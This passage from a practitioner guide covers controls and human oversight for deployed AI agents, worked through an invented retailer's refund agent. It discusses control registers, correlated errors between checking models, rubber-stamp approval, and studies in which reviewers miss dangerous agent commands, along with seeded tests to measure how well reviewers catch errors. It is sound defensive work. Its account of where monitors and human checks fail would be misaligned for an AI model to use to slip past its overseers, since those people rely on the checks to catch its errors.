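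GovTech Singapore's framework sorts controls by how necessary they are. As Khoo and colleagues describe it, teams must adopt Level 0 controls and should adopt or meaningfully adapt Level 1 controls, while Level 2 controls are recommended for high-risk systems. For agents that make payments, the draft list includes at Level 1 a separate system to carry out transactions, so that the agent can only propose them. The retailer's payment system works in a similar way. Fraud detection is at Level 2. Another Level 1 control requires the user to confirm every transaction. This makes sense for an agent that buys its user a plane ticket, but it doesn't prevent refund fraud, because a dishonest customer would confirm his own refund. The levels are a convenient way to set a minimum, provided someone still checks what each control would achieve for the particular agent.

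Stanford Law School's *From Principles to Practice* sets out the most detailed scheme, a research project's table of 48 controls. The table sorts them into 11 domains, such as security and documentation, and six functions, such as preventive, detective and corrective. It also links each control to the principles it serves. Stanford Law School's *From Logging to Transparency* gives the example of sandboxing (running an agent in an isolated environment), which serves both safety and security. This arrangement would suit a firm that has to show a regulator how it puts a principle into practice. However, some of the 48 controls, such as a forecast of how widely people will adopt a system, wouldn't stop or detect a failure. The table is also expected to grow.

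*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) comes closest to the three families. Its four categories are governance and oversight, technical and security, operational process, and transparency and accountability. A measure from the last category, such as a public report on an agent's mistakes, would usually be a governance or process control under the three families. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) reports that this taxonomy grouped 831 measures from 13 existing frameworks. It adds four categories and nine subcategories based on responses to real incidents. Written guidance evidently did not cover some of what organisations do when a system fails, so a firm should expect to revise its initial labels.

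Many firms already use SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency NIST, which groups the controls into its own families, such as access control and incident response. NIST plans overlays that adapt the catalogue to particular uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) lists the volume on agents as the last of five, with the whole series due to be final in 2027. A firm that uses SP 800-53 can add NIST's labels in an extra column of its register now and check them against the agent overlay when it appears.

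### Software rules, instructions and filters

IMDA recommends that firms consider enforcing rules in software rather than relying on prompt instructions, especially for higher-risk actions. If an agent shouldn't use a tool, the firm can block the tool instead of telling the agent not to use it. If the agent has to follow steps in a fixed order, engineers can build that order into the workflow. Prompt instructions also tend to vary with who writes them, whereas a rule in a shared system applies equally to every agent using that system.

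The developers Lee and colleagues interviewed typically used prompts to define what their agents could do, including which users' permissions to respect and what to share with outside tools. Eight of the 35 raised the risk that an agent would break such rules, and one of them concluded that "the constraints [to the agent] are not really constraints."

Instructions are still worth writing. If the refund agent's instructions mention the cap, the agent will usually pass a $900 claim straight to staff instead of trying to pay it and failing, which saves time for the customer and the staff.

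IMDA describes a much stricter arrangement at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company that provides technology for processing private data. Its payroll agent calculates and pays salaries each month. Before each run, the human resources director issues a credential that defines which employee records the agent may use and caps the total transfer at the base salary bill plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any it doesn't allow. The agent never receives salaries or bank account numbers, so an attacker can't trick it into revealing them.

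The credential covers only one payroll cycle, so nobody has to remember to withdraw the authority afterwards. Many firms could copy that feature without buying special hardware. But a ceiling on the total wouldn't catch an agent that swapped two employees' salaries. Terminal 3 also sells the kind of technology it describes.

Some harms are too varied for fixed rules. A rule can block a message that contains a 16-digit card number, but it won't catch "she's moved in above the bakery on Mill Road", which gives away a customer's address. IMDA accepts that safeguards based on a model can be the most effective when a risk is hard to define, as with harmful content. At the retailer, such a filter could read each outgoing message and hold any that seems to reveal another customer's details. It would miss some leaks and hold some harmless messages. If it wrongly held 2 percent of the replies to 20,000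 monthly requests, staff would have 400 more messages to check each month, or 40 hours of work at six minutes each.

Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company, uses both approaches for an agent that fills in security questionnaires. According to IMDA, a separate model judges whether each answer addresses the question and matches the evidence, and the system also calculates numerical scores. The agent gets up to three attempts to pass before the system stops it. Early versions sometimes relied on expired documents, which Cyber Sierra fixed by organising the documents so that the system selected only current and relevant ones. Handling the two problems separately was sensible, because software can look up a document's expiry date, while judging whether an answer addresses a question requires some interpretation.

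A firm also needs to limit the damage from a filter's mistakes. The retailer lets the filter hold a message but not release a payment. If the filter stops responding, the software holds all outgoing messages until the filter works again. IMDA similarly advises that an agent's action should be denied by default when the approval system fails.

### Two controls that fail together

Suppose dishonest customers send 500 false claims of $195 each in a month, and two checks examine every claim. Each check misses 10 percent of them. If their failures are unrelated, 50 claims get past the first check and five of those also get past the second, costing the retailer $975. If both checks miss the same claims, all 50 get through and cost $9,750, almost all of the retailer's $10,000 monthly appetite for mistaken refunds.

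Two checks that both use language models will probably fall in between. Reid and colleagues cite a finding that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, got this figure by comparing 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong options, so wrong answers chosen at random would have matched 33 percent of the time. The researchers also compared 349 models on another 12,032 questions, most with ten options. On those questions, the models' wrong answers matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

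Buying the second model from a different company seems to help only a little. Other things being equal, two models from the same company gave matching wrong answers more often than two from different companies, by about 2 percentage points on the first set of questions and about 7 on the second. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. Two models from different companies with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

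The retailer can't put the 60 percent figure straight into its refund calculation, because the figure measures how often two wrong answers match, and the retailer needs to know how often one check misses a claim that the other has missed. If a check can only answer "valid" or "false", two wrong answers about the same claim always match. The retailer can measure the overlap by running both checks on, say, 200 old claims that turned out to be false. If each check misses 20 and the failures are unrelated, about two claims should get past both. If 15 do, the second check catches only five of the 20 that the first missed, and the money might be better spent elsewhere.

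Kim and colleagues also used models to judge other models' answers, which is closer to what a checking agent does. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted a wrong answer whenever they would have given the same one. The overrating was especially noticeable when both models came from the same company.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) provides more recent evidence of this. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of questions correctly, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one. Many of the shared mistakes came from a tempting wrong option, so the results may overstate how often two fraud checks would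 miss the same claim. Even so, adding more models to a panel does not dependably make it safer.

Firms already rely on controls of this kind. Fourteen of the 35 developers Lee and colleagues interviewed described steps to validate an agent's actions, including using other agents or models to judge its work. Seventeen worried that their controls were inconsistent, often because those controls also ran on language models. One said such a control introduced "another point of failure". Another had built a validator agent that lacked training in the subject, so it could not always tell whether an explanation fitted the steps the main agent recommended. All the developers worked for one company and were describing their own products, so the numbers don't show how common the problem is elsewhere.

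It is better to combine controls that fail for different reasons. A well-written false claim may fool both the agent and a model that checks it, but it doesn't affect the payment system's arithmetic. Ordinary controls can share weaknesses too. A false entry in the order database can mislead the refund agent, the fraud-checking agent and the human reviewer, and two alerts will both fail if they go to the same unread mailbox. Owners should record these shared parts in each control's dependency field.

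### The refund agent's register

The table shows eight entries from the invented retailer's register, shortened to fit. The letter in each identifier gives the family: G for governance, P for process and A for agent.

| Control | Risk | Function | Owner | Enforced by | Depends on | Test | Last result and exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-1: Only the finance director may raise the cap | Staff loosen the cap to clear a backlog | Prevention | Finance director | Written authority | A full record of changes to the cap | Monthly: compare each change with her signed decision | Passed |
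| G-2: At $15,000 of mistaken refunds in a month, the finance director lowers the cap or the product manager stops the agent | Losses above the tolerance | Recovery | Finance director | Board decision | P-2; someone able to stop the agent | Twice a year: rehearse with invented losses | Never tested |
| P-1: Staff approve each refund above $200 | Large false claims | Prevention | Refunds team leader | A person | A-1; the customer's history on screen | Monthly: plant false claims in the queue | Failed, because the screen left out earlier claims |
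| P-2: Staff check 1,000 paid refunds a month, chosen at random | Unnoticed mistakes | Recovery | Financial controller | A person | Stock records and complaints | Quarterly: a colleague rechecks 50 | Passed |
| A-1: No more than $200 per customer in 30 days without approval | Large or split false claims | Prevention | Payments engineering manager | Software rule | Accurate customer records | Monthly: try $201, then two payments of $195 | Passed |
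| A-2: No more than $3,000 in any 60 minutes, with an alert at the limit | A fault that pays out quickly | Prevention and recovery | Payments engineering manager | Software rule | Someone able to stop the agent | Monthly: trigger the alert at night | Passed |
| A-3: The agent's login can't read card numbers or edit orders | Disclosure; unauthorised changes | Prevention | Security lead | Software rule | A login that nobody else uses | Monthly: try to open a card record and edit an order | Passed; may edit delivery addresses until 31 December |
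| A-4: A filter holds messages that reveal another customer's details | Disclosure | Prevention | Product manager | A model's judgement | The same supplier's model as the agent | Monthly and after each model change: send planted addresses | Out of date, because the model has changed since the test |

The register shows problems that would be hard to see if each owner kept a separate list. A-2 and G-2 both depend on someone stopping the agent, but no entry covers the stop itself. The retailer should add one, with the on-call service manager as its owner and a monthly practice stop as its test. G-2 also depends on the count of mistakes from P-2. If the financial controller's staff fall behind, losses could pass $15,000 without the finance director knowing she has to act.

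Only agent controls protect customers' details. A-3 can't prevent every disclosure, because the agent needs to read names and addresses to do its job. A-4 uses a model from the same supplier as the agent. The retailer could add a process control by having someone in customer service read a random sample of sent messages each month. This would also catch messages that the filter wrongly let through.

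### How registers go wrong

Registers easily collect duplicates. Khoo and colleagues' draft list, whose controls are numbered up to 88, has two that limit how many queries an agent may send to external systems at once, in almost the same words. Two others require a person's approval before high-impact actions, one at Level 0 and the other at Level 1. A team that found only the Level 1 version might think it could adapt a control that the Level 0 version makes compulsory. In a firm's own register, duplicates often appear when two departments enter the same control, and each owner may then assume the other is testing it. The head of risk should merge such entries unless the two controls can fail separately.

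Other entries describe controls that nobody tests. Staff may write these entries to get an agent approved and never return to them. They are easy to find because the last test result is either blank or older than the latest change to the agent. Until somebody tests such a control, the retailer should estimate residual risk as if it didn't exist. This may overstate the risk when a control works, but it gives the control's owner a reason to test it.

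Some entries, such as "appropriate oversight of refunds", are too vague to test because nobody could say what would count as failure. Warnings to users cause a similar problem. A developer interviewed by Lee and colleagues had used a disclaimer about the agent's possible mistakes, and called it "a crappy solution" that amounted to giving up. Every entry should identify what the control stops, detects, checks or makes possible.

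The last common fault is to treat a long register as a sign of safety. Twenty-two of the 35 developers said that reducing risks added to engineering costs, and these costs continued after launch because controls needed maintenance as risks changed. Suppose a firm has 300 agents with ten controls each and tests every control four times a year. At half an hour each, those 12,000 tests take 6,000 hours, the work of three or four people. Without those people, most of the register's 3,000 entries will have old test results.

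Shared controls reduce the work considerably. For example, one test of a limit on the retailer's combined agent payments covers all five agents. The retailer can also shorten the register by asking each owner what would get worse if the control disappeared. If the owner can't think of anything, the entry is probably a duplicate or was never a control.

If executives want a single figure, the head of risk should report the share of controls that have passed an up-to-date test, which is five out of eight for the refund agent. The total number of controls is a poor substitute, because it rises whenever somebody adds a duplicate.

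## Designing human oversight that stays effective

Only control P-1 in the refund agent's register failed its latest test. It requires staff at the invented retailer to approve each refund above $200. The screen left out customers' earlier claims, so reviewers approved planted claims that the history would have exposed. An engineer can probably repair the screen in a day or two. It is harder to design a review that people will still do properly after several thousand cases, and to know whether they are doing so.

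### Which actions need approval

An approval checkpoint requires an agent to wait for a human decision before it acts. IMDA suggests checkpoints for high-stakes actions such as editing sensitive data, irreversible ones such as making a payment, and unusual ones such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users may add their own checkpoints, such as one for purchases above a certain amount.

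Read literally, the advice on payments would send every refund to a person. At six minutes a case, reviewing all 20,000 requests would take 2,000 hours a month, while reviewing the 1,000 above the cap takes 100. The retailer therefore requires approval only for large or unusual payments. Elsewhere, irreversible actions may be rare enough for people to review them all. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) classified almost a million actions by agents that use the company's Claude models. Only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, though a model did the classifying and couldn't see everything that happened afterwards.

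The cap catches large claims but not odd ones, so the retailer adds three more checkpoints.

| Proposed action | Why a person decides | Who decides | Time allowed | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund above $200 | High stakes | Refunds reviewer | One working day | Payment stays on hold; senior reviewer gets the case |
| Refund to a card that didn't pay for the order | Hard to recover | Refunds reviewer | One working day | Payment stays on hold; senior reviewer gets the case |
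| Fourth claim from one customer in 90 days | Out of pattern | Senior reviewer, who sees all four claims | Two working days | Payment stays on hold; team leader gets the case |
| New address for a parcel already on its way | Could send goods to a stranger | Customer service supervisor | Two hours | The old address stands |

If the last three rows add 400 cases a month, the total rises from 100 hours to 140, which is nearly all of one person's working time.

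Two agents with similar accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To reach the same 76 percent reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's. At 20,000 requests a month, that difference would mean 1,920 extra reviews, or 192 hours of work at six minutes per review. A firm choosing between two agents should use the pilot to measure how much review each one needs to reach the required reliability.

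### Who reviews, what they see and how long they have

A reviewer should be able to do the task without the agent. IMDA warns that people who produce software by describing it to an agent may lack the expertise to judge the code. The retailer's reviewers should have experience handling claims themselves, and their pay shouldn't depend on how quickly they clear the queue.

Reviewers also need the right information on the screen. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval requests in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that inadequate user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval request was uninformative (a few cases involved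 both). These were all reports of problems, so they can't show how often a review prevented one.

"Approve refund of $640?" is too little information for a reviewer, who also needs the order, the relevant part of the returns policy, the customer's earlier claims and a note of anything the agent couldn't confirm. IMDA advises keeping requests short and including the risk or a confidence score. It also cautions that a model's written reasoning may not accurately explain its actions, so a persuasive summary from the agent is weak evidence that the claim is valid.

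Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe anchoring, people's tendency to agree with a system's decision when they see it before forming their own. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes that the reviewer record a judgement before seeing the machine's recommendation. If this added a minute to each of the 1,000 large refunds, the retailer would need about 17 more hours of review a month. The retailer could reserve this step for claims above $500.

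The time allowed for a decision has to be longer than a competent reviewer needs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends that actions too fast for this run within preset limits instead of waiting in a queue. The retailer's reviewer normally gets 50 large refunds a day, which take her five hours, or six minutes each. If 100 arrive, she has less than five minutes for each in an eight-hour day. The team leader has to tell her in advance to let the queue grow, because otherwise she will probably work faster.

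If nobody answers a request for approval, IMDA recommends refusing the action by default. For the refund agent, this means holding the payment without rejecting the claim, and telling the customer when to expect a decision. Refusal isn't always safer, for example when another agent asks to freeze a gift card that a customer has reported stolen. A freeze is easier to reverse than a spent balance, so the agent should freeze the card until somebody answers. The firm should therefore choose a default for each action.

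### How Tencent's CodeBuddy asks for approval

CodeBuddy is a coding agent that the Chinese technology company Tencent developed and its engineers use. It can plan, write, test and deploy software. IMDA describes how Tencent decides when CodeBuddy should ask the engineers before acting. Asking about every step would exhaust them, so whether it asks by default depends on the action.

Tencent's CodeBuddy can read files without approval, but it needs approval to change files, run shell commands (typed instructions that the computer carries out directly) or make network requests. Approval to change files expires at the end of the session, while approval to run shell commands can be permanent for a command or a project. For outside tools, Tencent uses lists of what to allow, ask about or deny, and a newly connected tool server has to pass a trust check before its first use.

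When CodeBuddy proposes a complicated command, it adds a plain-language explanation. In IMDA's example, the command backs up a database, and the explanation says where the copy will go, that the engineer will have to enter a password and that the original will not change. The explanation helps only if it is correct, and the same system that proposed the command may have written it.

CodeBuddy can also ask again about a command that resembles one the engineer has already approved. For example, if an engineer has permanently allowed a command that fetches documentation from a website, CodeBuddy can require new approval when a later version also writes an unexpected file. This is the best part of the design, because approving a harmless action shouldn't also approve a harmful one that looks similar.

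The permanent approvals are the weakest part of CodeBuddy's design. A shell command can do more damage than a single file edit, yet approval for it can last longer. Users and organisations can also loosen the defaults for a project, which is reasonable for a prototype but leaves the choice partly to the people most tired of approval requests. A firm that copies the design could make every approval expire after 30 days and let only the security team loosen the defaults on projects that handle customers' data. IMDA's account includes no figures on how many mistakes CodeBuddy's users catch.

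### Laboratory evidence on whether people catch errors

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but broke a less obvious requirement. The participants knew the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 attempts at these two tasks. In 34 of the 43 attempts where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

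Beginners fixed 17 percent of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference to the share they fixed. A firm should therefore give more weight to reviewers' skill in the work they are checking than to their experience with AI agents.

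Participants fixed 28 percent of the hidden faults in the first three tasks and 51 percent in the last three. They saw how their first solutions had done before starting the last three, so feedback or practice may have helped. A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 cases involved only six people, so this result is tentative.

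Giving people a clearer record of an agent's work doesn't necessarily make them much better at judging its answers. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a redesigned record for a web-browsing agent that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Twelve employees of a large technology company judged whether the agent's answers were correct, half using the new version and half the old. Those using the new version took an average of 230 seconds when they correctly spotted a wrong answer, compared with 271 for those using the old one. But overall accuracy hardly differed (77 percent compared with 73), and when people wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was higher with the new version (4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6). In an earlier study in the same series, people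 often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable.

The largest experiment is also the closest to routine approval. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Partway through, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier, which sorts commands into safe and risky, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent).

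Anthropic was justifying its decision to let the classifier replace most requests for approval, and the testers had nothing of their own to lose. People protecting their own data may well do better, but neither caveat easily explains the decline over a session. The two methods also overlapped heavily. People stopped only six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, so adding their approval would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

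### Evidence from ordinary work

Field data shows how people behave in real work, but usually not which of their decisions were mistakes. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The reviewers wrote 11,429 reviews over seven months, approving 30.1 percent of submissions in the earlier half of their reviews and 36.8 percent in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 percent between the first and last tenths of their reviews.

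Yu and colleagues consider habit the most likely explanation for reviewers approving more of the agents' code, which seems right. The submissions weren't getting smaller, and approval of code written by people in the same projects fell over the period. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But the study had no direct measure of code quality, so the agents' code may have improved, and some of the change could be justified trust.

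Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of its requests to take a single action but reject 39 percent of the plans it presents. They clearly give plans more thought, though part of the gap may come from users who reject a plan because they have changed their minds. About half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

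As users gain experience with an agent, they seem to move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with 750 did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, likewise found developers setting limits in advance, planning jointly with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. The developers also took shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that code was correct.

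In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. A firm that widens an agent's permissions because people repeatedly approve its requests may be mistaking fatigue for growing trust.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns programmers. The retailer's reviewers look at simpler cases, which may help them, but they see far more cases in a row.

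### Why override rate and response time mislead

The override rate is the share of an agent's proposed actions that reviewers reject or change. IMDA suggests tracking this rate and reviewers' response times, because a low rate or quick responses may mean that people approve without looking. Both are easy to collect, but neither measures how many errors get through.

Suppose the retailer compares two months of 1,000 large refunds each, and reviewers reject only proposals that are wrong.

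| | March | September |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals from the agent | 20 (2 percent) | 60 (6 percent) |
| Share that reviewers catch | 90 percent | 30 percent |
| Proposals rejected | 18 | 18 |
| Override rate | 1.8 percent | 1.8 percent |
| Errors missed | 2 (0.2 percent of cases) | 42 (4.2 percent of cases) |

If the missed refunds average $400, they cost $800 in March and $16,800 in September, which alone exceeds the board's tolerance of $15,000. This could happen quite easily over a single summer in which the supplier changes the model, errors triple and the reviewers get used to approving.

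Response time can rise without reviews getting more attention. While comments declined in Yu and colleagues' data, the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because reviews were waiting in longer queues. Time spent on the case itself is a more useful measure. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they resolved the hidden fault and 5.8 where they missed it. But a skilled reviewer can be quick, and one who knows she is being timed can leave a case open without working on it.

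The override rate is much more useful when compared with an independent estimate of the agent's error rate. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't reviewing. At the retailer, a second person could recheck a random sample of large refunds without seeing the first decision. If she finds that 6 percent of the agent's proposals were wrong, an override rate of 1.8 percent means most errors are getting through. Hsu and colleagues would also measure how often reviewers edit proposals, and would check the quality of a sample of reviews. They note that if approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy than its documents state.

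### Seeded test cases

The most direct remedy is to plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch. The retailer writes false claims, puts them in the queue among real ones and records the decisions. Hsu and colleagues recommend that the system block these test actions before they have any effect, so that approving a test claim never triggers a payment.

Suppose reviewers catch 45 of 50 planted claims (90 percent) in the first quarter and 30 of 50 (60 percent) in the third. The 95 percent intervals, which are the ranges of true rates reasonably consistent with each result, are about 79 to 96 percent and 46 to 72 percent. They don't overlap, so the decline is almost certainly real, provided the two sets of claims were equally difficult. If there were only ten claims in each quarter and reviewers caught nine and then six, the intervals would be about 60 to 98 percent and 31 to 83 percent,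 and the retailer couldn't tell a real decline from chance.

Good test cases take effort to design. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on research papers with planted errors, but the first set of errors was so basic that the models caught them immediately. Some better cases came from deleting information, such as the sentence explaining how a key result was calculated. For the retailer, a claim with a genuine receipt but no record that the item came back is a better test than an obviously forged receipt.

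The test also has to count valid claims that reviewers wrongly reject, because someone who rejects everything catches every false claim. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, combine the two rates in a standard measure of how well a person tells good cases from bad:

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of valid cases rejected)

Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so z(50 percent) is 0 and z(90 percent) is about 1.28. A reviewer who catches 90 percent of false claims and rejects 5 percent of valid ones scores 2.9. A second reviewer, who catches 60 percent and also rejects 5 percent of valid claims, scores 1.9. A third, who catches 90 percent but rejects 30 percent of valid claims, scores 1.8. If the retailer counts only the false claims caught, the third reviewer looks as good as the first. But she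 is no better than the second at telling false claims from valid ones, and catches more of them because she is quicker to reject any claim.

Planting errors in the reviewers' queue tests only the reviewers. A false claim that never reaches them can still cost money, so the retailer should also submit some test claims as a customer would. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes this kind of measure for AI developers, the share of planted flaws that neither automated monitors nor people catch. It compares this to medical laboratories, which must test samples with known results alongside patients' samples or face sanctions.

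### The costs and ethics of testing staff

If each planted claim takes half an hour to write and six minutes to review, 50 claims take about 30 hours a quarter. The retailer can plant around 17 a month, check each month's misses for faults in the screen, and calculate a catch rate only for the whole quarter. At a true error rate of 2 percent, reviewers would otherwise see about 20 bad proposals a month, so the tests nearly double the number. This may keep reviewers more alert, which is useful, but the measured catch rate may then be somewhat higher than an untested team would achieve.

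Secret tests can feel like traps, so the retailer should tell reviewers, before they start, that the queue contains planted claims, what the tests are for and who sees the results. It needn't say which claims are planted. If staff have elected representatives, it should agree the rules with them. Each reviewer should be shown the planted claims she missed soon afterwards, with an explanation, because this feedback is the part of the testing most likely to help her.

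The retailer shouldn't discipline someone over a few missed cases. Three reviewers who share 50 planted claims see about 17 each, which is too few to rank them fairly. When the whole team scores low, the cause is more often the workload, the screen or the instructions, which are the responsibility of the person who designed the review. Reviewers who expect punishment will protect themselves by rejecting doubtful claims, and honest customers will wait longer for their money.

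### Alternatives to approving each case

Checking a sample of actions afterwards costs less than approving each one in advance, and it delays nobody. The retailer's staff already check 1,000 paid refunds a month, which takes 100 hours at six minutes each. The money has already been paid by then, so sampling suits actions that are small or easy to undo and is a poor substitute for approving a $900 refund in advance.

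Automated monitoring can check every case and pass only the suspicious ones to people. Suppose 190 of the agent's 19,000 small payments are mistaken, and a monitor flags 89 percent of those and 2 percent of the valid ones. Staff then receive about 545 cases, which take 55 hours to review, and 31 percent of them are real mistakes. Reviewers who find a mistake in about one case in three have much more reason to keep looking than those who find one in a hundred. The 89 percent comes from Anthropic's figure for dangerous commands, and false refund claims may be harder to recognise.

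Simon Willison, who blogs about AI software, agrees that automated checks are better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but notes that 11 percent of the dangerous commands would still have passed. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. How much a monitor catches also depends on how much it is allowed to examine. In a test for *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked financial summaries that sometimes contained one planted wrong figure. It caught a third of the errors when it could look up one figure and all of them when it could look up nine.

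Fewer, more demanding checkpoints make better use of reviewers' attention. A firm can ask reviewers to approve a plan instead of each step, as the coding agent Devin does. This works less well if the agent may change the plan later, so the agent should have to ask again when it departs from the plan. Plan approval also doesn't suit refunds, which have few steps. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests requiring reviewers to give a written reason before they approve or reject. The retailer could ask for one on refunds above $500.

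Yu and colleagues propose rotating reviewers and auditing anyone with a long run of approvals. If a reviewer should be rejecting 1.8 percent of cases, the chance of 200 approvals in a row is under 3 percent, so a run that long is worth checking. But a reviewer who has just rotated in won't recognise customers who have tried the same story before. Monthly rotation may also be too slow if attention fades within a session, as it did among Anthropic's testers. Splitting the day's 50 cases between two people who each have other work is probably better.

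Training helps people recognise particular failures. IMDA describes how X0PA, which sells recruitment software, teaches users that its agents can misread unusual careers and are less reliable when a candidate's records are thin. Recruiters must approve shortlists and final selections. But they see the agent's matching scores, which could anchor their judgement, and X0PA can use their feedback to refine the system, so careless approvals might make the agent worse. General warnings about automation bias seem less effective. Gan and Gan cite research showing that the bias affects experts too and that neither training nor instructions has prevented it.

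### Keeping reviewers' own skills

Reviewers learned to judge claims by handling them, and an agent that takes over the easy ones removes much of that practice. The clearest evidence of how this may affect skill comes from a study of colonoscopy (bowel examination) cited by Gan and Gan. After several centres introduced AI assistance, doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 22.4 percent of the examinations they performed without it, down from 28.4 percent before. The study was observational, so different patients or less effort could explain part of the fall.

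Gan and Gan also model an organisation that weighs the cost of practice against the cost of errors. With a weak automated checker, its staff keep practising, and it detects 86.8 percent of errors while the checker works and 75 percent when the checker first fails. With a very good checker, practice no longer seems worth the money, and the organisation detects 99.3 percent of errors while the checker works but only 21.5 percent when it fails. These numbers are simulated, but the reasoning is persuasive, because the better the tool, the harder it is to justify paying people to work without it.

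Retraining staff after a failure comes too late to help with the first decisions. Another of their examples divides time into periods of no fixed length. Staff lose 10 percent of their skill each period and training takes four periods to have any effect, so they need to start about 37 percent above the required level to stay above it until then.

In some industries, regulators set the minimum practice people need to stay qualified. In the United States, a nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts a quarter to keep an active licence, and one who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. An airline pilot must have made three takeoffs and landings in the aircraft type within the previous 90 days.

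The retailer can do something similar on a small scale by having each reviewer handle 20 claims a week, including some of the planted ones, without the agent's summary or recommendation. This takes each reviewer two hours. If the fraud-checking agent stops working, the retailer can tell reviewers to hold more of the doubtful claims until it is back up. Customers would wait longer, but in Gan and Gan's model, raising the false alarm rate from 5 to 20 percent lifts the worst figure from 21.5 to 50.6 percent.

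### Is oversight at scale only a formality?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that oversight "degrades the overseer". An agent produces more material than a person can follow, asks for approval so often that the person stops reading, and takes over the work that maintained their skills. The experiments give this argument a good deal of support. If people stop only 13.6 percent of clearly dangerous commands, a firm that lists human approval among its main controls may be protecting itself more from criticism than from errors, and the reviewer's main role is to take the blame.

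This is a good argument against asking people to approve everything, but a weaker one against a few checkpoints where a skilled person has the facts, enough time and a real chance of finding something wrong. Mitchell and colleagues would still keep oversight, with developers adding deliberate pauses and making agents easier to follow, and deployers providing training, rotation and practice. These measures are plausible, but few firms can yet show that they work over months of routine use.

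People also do things that a catch rate doesn't measure. A reviewer who sees five customers complain about the same late courier can tell the head of customer service that the returns policy is unfair. The product manager can stop the agent without reading any claims. Neither task requires anyone to stay alert through thousands of similar cases.

The retailer can test its own reviewers, so it doesn't have to settle the argument in general. If they catch only 60 percent of planted claims for two quarters running, even after it has repaired the screen and reduced the workload, it should stop counting P-1 as a working control. Lowering the $200 cap would make things worse by sending more cases to the same people. The retailer could instead have staff decide large claims without a proposal from the agent, or have the payment system hold large refunds until the warehouse has scanned the returned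 item.

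## Testing controls and managing change after deployment

The invented retailer plants false refund claims to check whether its reviewers still catch them. The other controls in the refund agent's register need tests too, and each result applies only to the system as it was on the day of the test. The retailer therefore has to decide how to test each control, how often, and which changes invalidate an old result.

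### Three questions about every control

A control can be badly designed, so that it wouldn't prevent the harm even if it worked perfectly. It can be well designed but switched off or missing from the live system, or it can be switched on and still not work. NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)*, a procedure for managing security risk, makes nearly the same distinctions by having assessors determine whether controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome".

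The table applies the three questions to one control from the agent family and one from the process family.

| Question | A-1: no more than $200 per customer in 30 days without approval | P-2: staff check 1,000 paid refunds a month |
|---|---|---|
| Is it well designed? | Ask an outsider to the team to plan a way of getting $400 without approval | List the mistakes that matter, and ask whether the records staff see would reveal each one |
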